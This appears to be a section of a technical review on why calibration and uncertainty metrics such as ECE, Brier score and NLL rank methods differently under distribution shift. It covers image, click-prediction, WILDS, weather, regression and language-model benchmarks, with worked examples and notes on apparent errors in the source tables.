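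The appendix lists the CIFAR-10 quartiles for NLL in reverse order. For the single network, the row labeled "25th" gives 2.356 and the row labeled "75th" gives 0.578. Someone probably computed the quartiles of the log-likelihood and then changed the sign. The medians are unaffected, and the other datasets' rows are in the right order.

The Brier scores don't match the paper's formula either. The formula divides by the number of classes, but the scores in the tables are undivided sums over the classes. With division, no ImageNet score could exceed 0.002, but the table gives 0.733 for the single network. The Criteo values are likewise twice the squared error of the click probability alone.

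Recomputing the scores also has pitfalls. An adapted copy of the calibration code from Google Research (2020) sums over classes but leaves out a constant of 1, so its Brier scores run from −1 to 1. Ovadia and colleagues rounded probabilities below one in a million to zero in their released ImageNet predictions to shrink the file, and this can make the NLL infinite.

### Where the rankings reverse

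These are the medians for three of the methods:

| Data | Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Single network | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| | Dropout | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| | Ensemble | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.127 |
| | Dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.034 |
| | Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.037 |
| Criteo | Single network | 0.385 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
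| | Dropout | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| | Ensemble | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.100 |

Each median is for one metric and one method across the shifted test sets. The median Brier score and median ECE in one row may therefore come from different corruptions, so calculations that combine them are only approximate.

### ImageNet: better calibration, worse probabilities

On ImageNet, dropout has less than half the single network's expected calibration error (ECE) but is worse on both proper scores. Dropout also has lower ECE and worse proper scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

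Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement explains how this is possible. Suppose a model's confidence is too high by g on every image. The calibration part of its Brier score is then at least g², and at most 2g² if all of the missing probability belongs to a single other class. Using the median ECE as g gives a calibration part of 0.010 to 0.021 for the single network and 0.002 to 0.004 for dropout. Better calibration should therefore have lowered dropout's Brier score by up to 0.02. Its score is instead 0.021 higher than the single network's, so its refinement part must be worse by roughly 0.03 to 0.04, which means its predictions separated the classes less well.

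Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since ImageNet was the only dataset on which the researchers didn't tune the methods' settings. One reviewer had asked for better tuning of the dropout models.

The paper describes dropout as consistently better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods on both image datasets. Because of this reversal, that is true on ImageNet for ECE, at all three quartiles, but not for the Brier score, where dropout's median of 0.754 is worse than temperature scaling's 0.726 and last-layer dropout's 0.723.

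### CIFAR-10: a tie in calibration

On CIFAR-10, dropout has a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, but its Brier score is 0.05 higher. The same calculation as before shows that the calibration parts of their Brier scores can differ by only about 0.001 or 0.002, so nearly all of the ensemble's Brier score advantage must come from refinement, which ECE does not measure.

The order on ECE also changes with the strength of the shift:

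| CIFAR-10, ECE | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The ensemble's ECE is higher than that of dropout and temperature scaling at the 25th percentile but far lower at the 75th. Averaging tends to cause underconfidence, which could explain this because it would keep the ensemble's ECE nearly flat until the corruption became strong. The tables can't confirm this because ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

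In a small repetition of the CIFAR-10 test, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*) trained 18-layer networks and tested them on images at the highest corruption severity. Dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate, at 57.8 and 57.5 percent, but the ensemble had lower NLL (1.68 against 2.05) and lower ECE (0.206 against 0.251). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the ensemble's lead under severe corruption.

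On CIFAR-10, the ranking of temperature scaling and variational inference also depends on the metric. Temperature scaling has the lower median ECE (0.049 against 0.064), while variational inference has the lower Brier score (0.363 against 0.392) and NLL (0.823 against 0.871). To get variational inference to work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues removed a standard normalization step from the network and changed its activation function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty method.

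### MNIST: the least accurate method wins under shift

On MNIST, variational inference has the lowest accuracy on unshifted digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. The paper shows these results only as curves, and the methods' accuracies under shift are hard to tell apart, so its better Brier score must come mostly from its probabilities. Variational inference is the least confident method overall, and its confident predictions are correct more often than those of the other methods.

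Suppose two models each classify 40 percent of heavily rotated digits correctly. One always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Their Brier scores are 1.08 and 0.81, where lower is better. Their accuracy is the same, so the whole difference comes from the calibration part of the score. On unshifted digits, where nearly every prediction is right, the lower confidence would make the score worse.

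Two reviewers asked why variational inference does so well on MNIST and not on the other datasets. The paper's only explanation is that the method is difficult to train on larger datasets and other architectures, and it warns that the order of methods on MNIST doesn't reflect their order elsewhere.

### Criteo: two measures of calibration disagree

On Criteo, the ensemble has the best median Brier score and NLL but a higher ECE than dropout and the single network. The paper also plots the reliability term of the Brier score, another measure of calibration, on which the ensemble does better than the other methods over most of the range of shifts. According to Ovadia and colleagues, reliability accounts for most of the deterioration in the Brier score and largely explains how the methods rank on it.

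The two measures can disagree because reliability squares the gaps and ECE doesn't. Suppose an ensemble's click probabilities are off by 0.10 on every advert, while a single network's are off by 0.05 on three quarters of the adverts and by 0.24 on the rest. The ensemble has the higher ECE, 0.100 against 0.098, but the lower reliability term, 0.020 against 0.033 when summed over both classes. The measured NLLs, 0.788 for the single network and 0.552 for the ensemble, are consistent with this explanation, since they suggest that the single network makes more errors with extreme confidence.

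The way the study estimated reliability may also have favored the ensemble. The Google Research code groups cases only by predicted class, as does the method described in the documentation for TensorFlow's *tfp.stats.brier_decomposition*. If the paper's plots used this method, as seems likely, they overstate the reliability term for any model whose confidence varies. Suppose a two-class model makes 200 predictions of the same class, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and is right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. It is perfectly calibrated, but the code compares each prediction with the group's overall accuracy of 0.75 and gives a reliability term of 0.045 instead of zero. Averaging several networks tends to make predictions less extreme, which would shrink this error for an ensemble.

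The same grouping might explain why the ensemble's resolution fell faster than any other method's, even though the ensemble was the best at ranking clicked adverts above unclicked ones at most levels of shift. If averaging pushes nearly every click probability below 0.5, almost all adverts end up in the "no click" group. The estimated resolution is then close to zero, however well the probabilities order the adverts within that group.

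Dropout's reliability and resolution worsened more slowly than the ensemble's, and dropout had the better Brier score once more than 60 percent of the categorical values were randomized.

Even the two proper scores rank methods differently on Criteo. Variational inference on the last layer has a worse median Brier score than the single network (0.396 against 0.385) but a much better NLL (0.633 against 0.788). This is probably again because the single network makes extreme errors, which affect NLL far more than the Brier score.

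Temperature scaling made the single network worse on all three metrics at all three quartiles. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would raise the network's confidence when it needed to be lower under shift.

### A constant forecast on Criteo

These comparisons don't show whether the methods' probabilities were still useful under shift. One way to find out is to compare them with a forecast that gives every advert the same click probability. The paper doesn't report this baseline, but it is easy to calculate from the share of adverts that people clicked.

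Ovadia and colleagues put the share of adverts that were clicked at about 25 percent. *AMEIR* (2020), a study of recommender systems that uses the same dataset, gives 25.62 percent. The benchmark's result for full variational inference is consistent with that figure. That model failed to train properly, and its Brier score stays at 0.512 whatever the shift. A model that gives every advert a click probability of practically zero would score twice the click share, which is 0.512 if the share is 25.6 percent.

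With a click share π of 0.2562, the constant forecast scores

$$\text{Brier} = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 0.381 \qquad\qquad \text{NLL} = -\pi\log\pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi) = 0.569$$

This calculation assumes that the benchmark's test set has the same click share as the data in *AMEIR* and that the forecaster knows this share. The second assumption is mild, because randomizing the features doesn't change the labels and the training data should have about the same share.

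| Criteo | Brier: 25th | Median | 75th | NLL: 25th | Median | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast (calculated) | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Single network | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.581 | 0.788 | 0.986 |
| Dropout | 0.350 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.624 |
| Ensemble | 0.336 | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.508 | 0.552 | 0.608 |

At the median, the ensemble is the only one of the seven methods that beats the constant forecast on both scores. At the 75th percentile, no method beats it on either. On NLL, the single network is worse than the constant forecast even at the 25th percentile. If the click share were exactly 25 percent, the constant forecast's scores would fall to 0.375 and 0.562, and the methods would look slightly worse by comparison.

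The constant forecast's Brier score, 0.381, is also the uncertainty term for this dataset. A model scores above 0.381 when its reliability term is larger than its resolution, meaning that miscalibration raises its score by more than telling the adverts apart lowers it. Perfect recalibration would bring any such model back to 0.381 or below. Judging by the scores, someone who took the shifted models' probabilities at face value would often have done better with the average click rate. The models may still have been useful, because one that still ranks clicked adverts above unclicked ones could help to choose which adverts to display.

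The baseline applies only to this dataset. Criteo says that, to save space in a larger, similar dataset, it kept different proportions of the clicked and unclicked adverts, so the share of 25.6 percent is probably artificial. In real traffic, where clicks are likely rarer, the constant forecast would have lower scores.

### Which gaps could be estimation error

The noise floor or ordinary sampling error could explain some of the small differences in ECE, and both depend on the size of the test sets. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which uses the same families of corrupted images, gives 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet.

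Dropout and the ensemble are best regarded as tied on median ECE for CIFAR-10, where dropout leads by only 0.003. If a model is right on about 75 percent of 10,000 images, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.004 from chance alone, and its ECE varies about as much when most gaps have the same sign. Taking the median of 80 corrupted sets removes some of this noise, but the sets share the same 10,000 images, so their errors are correlated. The ensemble's lower confidence may also raise its noise floor slightly. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble leads by 0.064, far more than estimation error could produce.

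Dropout and temperature scaling are also effectively tied at the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, with ECEs of 0.021 and 0.022. The ensemble's ECE of 0.031 is probably a real difference from these two, though with 15 bins a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.01 on test sets of this size.

On ImageNet, the noise floor is at most about 0.007 at the confidence levels considered earlier. The median gap of 0.059 between dropout and the single network is too large for this noise to explain, but noise could explain dropout's lead over the ensemble at the 25th percentile (0.017 against 0.022). Ovadia and colleagues released predictions from five independently trained models per method for CIFAR-10 and Criteo, but only one set per method for ImageNet, so the released predictions can't show how much the ImageNet results would change with retraining.

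On Criteo, the single network scores 0.097 and the ensemble 0.100. This lead of 0.003 is as small as dropout's on CIFAR-10, but sampling error is less likely to explain it. *AMEIR* tested on 4.6 million adverts, which puts the noise floor below 0.001. If the benchmark's test set was of similar size, the difference is probably real. The single network also leads at the other two quartiles. But gaps can cancel within bins even in a large test set, so a different choice of bins could still reverse the lead.

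## Disagreements between metrics in later studies

The 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues relied on synthetic shifts. Later studies cover natural shifts, pretrained models and tasks other than image classification. Metrics often disagree in these studies too, with or without shift.

### Satellite images and wildlife photographs

Seligmann and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on six WILDS datasets, fine-tuning pretrained networks on five of them. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and iVON, a form of variational inference with a different training procedure. They also tested SWAG, which fits a distribution to weights saved late in training, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights of the last layer. For most methods, they also averaged several independently trained models.

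One dataset contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, with test images from different years than the training images. These are the results for the ensembles over all regions:

| Ensemble of | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks (deep ensemble) | 56.9% | 2.141 | 0.128 |
| Dropout networks | 57.1% | 2.150 | 0.122 |
| SWAG models | 57.0% | 2.016 | 0.124 |
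| iVON models | 56.0% | 2.060 | 0.112 |
| Variational inference models | 56.1% | 2.617 | 0.102 |
| Laplace models | 51.7% | 2.744 | 0.059 |

The two ensembles with the lowest ECE have the highest NLL. Across all six, the calculated rank correlation between the two metrics is −0.71.

Lower accuracy can explain part of the Laplace ensemble's high NLL, but the variational ensemble is nearly as accurate as the deep ensemble. The variational ensemble probably gives the true class almost no probability on some inputs it misclassifies, and ECE doesn't measure the probability given to the true class in those cases. The individual models show the same pattern. Variational inference and iVON are about equally accurate (50.9 and 50.5 percent). Variational inference has the lower ECE (0.293 against 0.348) but a much higher NLL (4.251 against 3.107).

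All of these ensembles except the Laplace one are mainly overconfident. A figure caption in the paper calls the models underconfident across all regions, but their signed errors are negative, which the paper defines as overconfidence.

On wildlife photographs from new cameras, averaging several Laplace models turned overconfidence into underconfidence of nearly the same size. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points and average confidence fell by about 5, so the signed error went from −0.052 to +0.046. ECE fell only from 0.053 to 0.046 because it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. NLL improved from 1.567 to 1.197.

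Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are typically less confident than single models but not automatically better calibrated. On CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption severity, averaging SWAG models improved accuracy and NLL but raised ECE from 0.018 to 0.082, because the single model was already well calibrated and the ensemble became underconfident.

The paper's wildlife results for familiar cameras are less reliable. The paper reports 81.3 percent accuracy for the single network on familiar cameras and 70.8 percent on new ones, but 75.2 percent for the deep ensemble on both. Five of the six ensembles have nearly identical values on every metric in the two tables. Someone probably entered the new-camera results in both tables, which would undermine the paper's statement that ensembles are less accurate on familiar cameras.

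### Product reviews, comments and cells

Another WILDS task is to predict the star rating of product reviews by people who don't appear in the training data. An ensemble of variational inference models had the best accuracy (70.9 percent) and NLL (0.748) of all the methods, but the third-highest ECE, at 0.105. The dropout ensemble had the lowest ECE, 0.012, with an accuracy of 66.0 percent and an NLL of 0.780.

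The variational ensemble has an average confidence of about 0.81 at an accuracy of 0.71. This gap adds at least 0.03 to its NLL, so perfect recalibration would lower the NLL to 0.72 or less. Choosing the dropout ensemble for its low ECE would sacrifice accuracy to avoid overconfidence that a higher temperature could largely correct.

When Seligmann and colleagues tested models that detect toxic online comments, the models' ranking depended more on which comments were scored than on which metric was used. They scored each model on all comments and on the group of comments where it was least accurate, with comments grouped by the demographic groups they mention.

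| | Deep ensemble | SWAG ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all comments | 0.010 | 0.184 |
| NLL, all comments | 0.204 | 0.388 |
| ECE, least accurate group | 0.349 | 0.183 |
| NLL, least accurate group | 1.416 | 0.819 |

ECE and NLL rank the methods the same way within each set of comments, but the ranking reverses between the sets. The SWAG ensemble's confidence is 18 percentage points too low overall and 18 points too high in the least accurate group. Its lower confidence hurts its scores on ordinary comments but helps on the difficult ones.

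In the most extreme case, a model has to identify from microscope images which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received. The test images come from new experimental batches.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 12.2% | 0.071 | 5.68 |
| Single network | 8.3% | 0.262 | 7.20 |
| Variational inference, narrow prior | 3.1% | 0.008 | 6.68 |
| iVON | 0.3% | 0.009 | 7.21 |
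| Equal probability for every class (calculated) | 0.1% | 0 | 7.04 |

iVON is almost always wrong, yet its ECE is among the lowest. Its average confidence is about 0.012, four times its accuracy, but the difference between two such small numbers is also small. iVON does just as badly on familiar batches, so shift isn't the cause.

The single network is right about 95 times as often as random guessing, but its NLL is also worse than that of equal probabilities, because its overconfidence outweighs what it has learned about the cells. It is level with iVON on NLL, although rescaling with a single temperature might make the network's probabilities useful and could do little for iVON's.

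### Where ECE and the Brier score give the same advice

Roschewitz and colleagues found much less disagreement. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks with natural shifts, using five training losses, applied ten recalibration methods, and reported both ECE and the Brier score. Both scores support their main advice for shifted data, which is to start from a foundation model (a network already trained on a large, broad dataset), average several networks if possible and, for a single network, add unrelated images to the calibration data.

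The agreement on recalibration is unsurprising. Most of the methods barely change refinement, so differences in the Brier score come mainly from calibration. Foundation models and ensembles improved both accuracy and calibration, so both scores favored them, though the Brier score did so more strongly.

Without recalibration, the best training loss depends on the score for at least one of the eight tasks. The best loss overall combined label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels, with entropy regularization, which rewards less concentrated predictions. This combination had the lowest ECE on seven tasks but the lowest Brier score on only six.

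ECE is also the main evidence for the trade-off between calibration on shifted and unshifted data and for the benefit of fitting temperatures before averaging. The comparisons of single networks average over several architectures, which could hide reversals between individual models.

### Rejecting uncertain weather forecasts

The Shifts project, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes a task of predicting temperature from weather measurements and climate models. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, compared one boosted decision-tree model with an ensemble of ten. Each model predicts a temperature and a variance. To evaluate rejection, they plotted error against the share of predictions kept, as in a risk-coverage curve.

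| | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized calibration error (lower is better) | 3.55 | 1.08 |
| Area under the squared-error curve (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Area under the F1 curve (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The normalized calibration error compares the typical error with the predicted standard deviation. If both models are overconfident throughout, their errors are on average about 4.6 and 2.1 times as large as predicted. The F1 curve counts a prediction as acceptable if its error is below a limit.

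The ensemble does better on calibration and on both rejection curves, but the best way to rank its predictions by uncertainty depends on the metric. Ranking them by total variance gives the better F1 area, 0.522 against 0.505 for ranking them by how much the ten models disagree. Ranking by disagreement gives the better squared-error area, 1.227 against 1.271. A likely reason is that a few very large errors can dominate the squared error, while F1 counts each unacceptable prediction once.

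Lakara and colleagues also propose a new uncertainty measure, which lowers the ensemble's squared-error area to 0.584. However, its formula seems to include the difference between the prediction and the observed temperature. If so, it can't be used to decide which forecasts to reject, because the observed temperature isn't known at that point.

### Regression scores that rank the same models in opposite orders

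In regression, the predictive distribution is a curve over possible values, and NLL depends on the curve's height at the true value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score by comparing the cumulative distribution with a step function at the true value. Calibration errors measure whether, for example, 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of the outcomes, or whether errors are as large as the predicted standard deviations.

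In their regression task, Seligmann and colleagues estimate the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images. On shifted images, iVON's estimates had the weakest correlation with actual wealth, at 0.25 compared with at least 0.46 for every other method. Yet iVON was second best on both likelihood and interval coverage. All the models assumed a measurement noise of 0.1, while their typical error was about 0.5, so their intervals were far too narrow. A method whose sampled networks disagree more has wider intervals, which here improved both scores even though the estimates were poor. The iVON result comes from a single training run.

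In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks on each of 16 real datasets, without deliberate shift, and ranked the datasets by each metric. NLL, CRPS and other proper scores produced similar rankings. Most calibration errors based on bins or confidence levels also produced rankings similar to one another, but these partly reversed the order given by the proper scores. On one dataset, the ensemble was highly reliable according to the proper scores but had the worst rating of all according to the calibration errors.

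This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares datasets instead of methods. CRPS has the same unit as the target, so it can be low because the target takes small values. Dividing by the average CRPS over all datasets doesn't correct for that. The group of proper scores also includes the root mean squared error, which ignores the predicted uncertainty, and sharpness, which ignores the outcomes, which suggests that the group partly reflects the size of the targets or errors.

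Wibbeke and colleagues also applied four recalibration methods and compared the scores before and after. A metric's units can't affect whether its score improves or worsens. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved by more than 3 percent while another worsened by more than 3 percent. A developer could therefore make almost any of these recalibrations look like a success or a failure by choosing the metric.

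Another test used predictions with known errors and made all the standard deviations 10 percent too small. The interval-based calibration errors almost always detected the change, while proper scores generally changed by less than 3 percent. For a bell-shaped distribution, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.3 percent. Most of a proper score is loss that even perfect probabilities would incur, so a small calibration fault changes the total very little, but it increases a calibration error by a large factor because that error starts near zero.

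They also multiplied the predicted values by 0.9, and several proper scores improved. They treat this as a failure of the scores, but the predictions may have improved. The scaling also shrinks the random error in each prediction, which lowers the expected squared error whenever the true value is within about 4.4 standard deviations of that random error from zero.

For these reasons, the benchmark doesn't settle which metric is best. It recommends the normalized calibration error that Lakara and colleagues used, but they point out that this error is zero for a model that gives every case the same uncertainty, as long as that uncertainty matches the overall error. In classification, a constant confidence can achieve a near-perfect ECE in the same way.

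### Language models and hedging

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, again without deliberate shift. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the words in the answer, a confidence score written in the model's response, and the response's hedging ("probably", "might"), which another language model rated. The rankings of the models by ECE and by failure AUROC were generally only weakly related, and were almost unrelated when confidence was measured by hedging.

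The ordinary Qwen3 models, which differ mainly in size, show how the relation depends on the source of confidence:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Hedging: ECE | Hedging: failure AUROC | Stated number: ECE | Stated number: failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.356 | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.526 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.337 | 0.778 | 0.499 | 0.584 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.328 | 0.743 | 0.370 | 0.691 |
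| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.299 | 0.732 | 0.320 | 0.712 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.247 | 0.723 | 0.266 | 0.704 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.218 | 0.705 | 0.228 | 0.689 |

When models express uncertainty by hedging, larger models have better ECE but mostly worse failure AUROC. When they state it as a number, both metrics improve with model size up to 8 billion parameters, after which failure AUROC declines slightly.

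Tao and colleagues attribute the small models' good failure AUROC to responses that don't follow the instructions. The rating model tends to give these responses low confidence, and many of them are wrong. These errors are easy to detect, so a good AUROC does not necessarily mean that the small models estimate their own limits better. ECE improves with size mainly because accuracy does. Accuracy rises from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.70 for the largest. If the models are overconfident throughout, their average confidence rises less, from about 0.60 to 0.92.

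The study dropped responses from which it could not extract an answer or a confidence, about 17 percent on average and up to 5,000 responses for the smallest Qwen3 model. The models were therefore scored on partly different questions. Some reasoning models ran out of space before answering, and if this happened more often on hard questions, dropping those responses would make these models look better.

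### Rules based on a handful of cases

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) studies methods that condense a large ensemble of decision trees into a short list of if-then rules, each with its own class probabilities. An older method, RuleCOSI+, sets these probabilities to the class frequencies among the training cases that a rule covers. If a rule covers only five cases and all of them belong to one class, that class gets a probability of 1. RCProb makes such probabilities less extreme, especially for rules that cover few cases.

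On 23 datasets without deliberate shift, RCProb reduced the median NLL by 71.9 percent for random forests and 62.5 percent for gradient boosting, the two types of tree ensemble tested. ECE also fell for both, but after correction for multiple tests the drop was statistically significant only for random forests. The study detected no difference in macro-F1, which averages classification performance over the classes.

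A calculation shows why NLL reacts so much more strongly than ECE. If rules of this kind make 100 predictions with a probability of 1 and 95 are right, the ECE is 0.05 but the NLL is infinite. A common correction adds one imaginary case of each class, which lowers the probability from 1 to 6/7, or 0.86, when there are two classes. The NLL then falls to 0.24, but the ECE rises to 0.09 because the rules are now underconfident, so the uncorrected rules look better on ECE alone.

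### Sorting the reversals by cause

Most of these reversals have one of four main causes, and only some of them involve shift:

| Main cause | Example | Deliberate or natural shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration against refinement | Variational ensemble on product reviews: best NLL, third-highest ECE | Yes |
| Weight on confident errors | Variational ensemble on satellite images: lower ECE but higher NLL than the deep ensemble | Yes |
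| Weight on confident errors | Rules with a probability of 1: low ECE, infinite NLL (calculated example) | No |
| Differences in accuracy | iVON on cell images: very low ECE, almost no correct predictions | Yes |
| Differences in accuracy | Larger Qwen3 models judged by hedging: better ECE, mostly worse failure AUROC | No |
| Estimator bias | Possible in small regression datasets, but not shown to cause a particular reversal | No |

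Differences in accuracy and refinement overlap, because a model that separates the classes better usually makes fewer mistakes. Comparing NLL at each model's best temperature would show whether a reversal comes from a uniform error in confidence, and comparing models at equal accuracy would show how much depends on the number of mistakes. The variational ensemble's result on satellite images is easier to interpret, because its accuracy is within one percentage point of the deep ensemble's while its NLL is 22 percent higher.

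Estimator bias probably doesn't explain the large reversals in Seligmann and colleagues' study. For most of their models, ECE equals the size of the signed error, so chance gaps of opposite sign can't have inflated it much. Sampling error does matter for small differences. On the wildlife photographs, the confidence intervals for the dropout ensemble's ECE (0.014) and the variational ensemble's (0.015) overlap, so their order means little. Wibbeke and colleagues found that calibration metrics for regression became unstable below about 500 to 1,000 cases, and several of their datasets were smaller than that.

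Two of the disagreements have other causes. The ranking on online comments depends on the group of comments, even though ECE and NLL agree within each group. The regression scores disagree partly because they compare datasets whose targets may have different scales.
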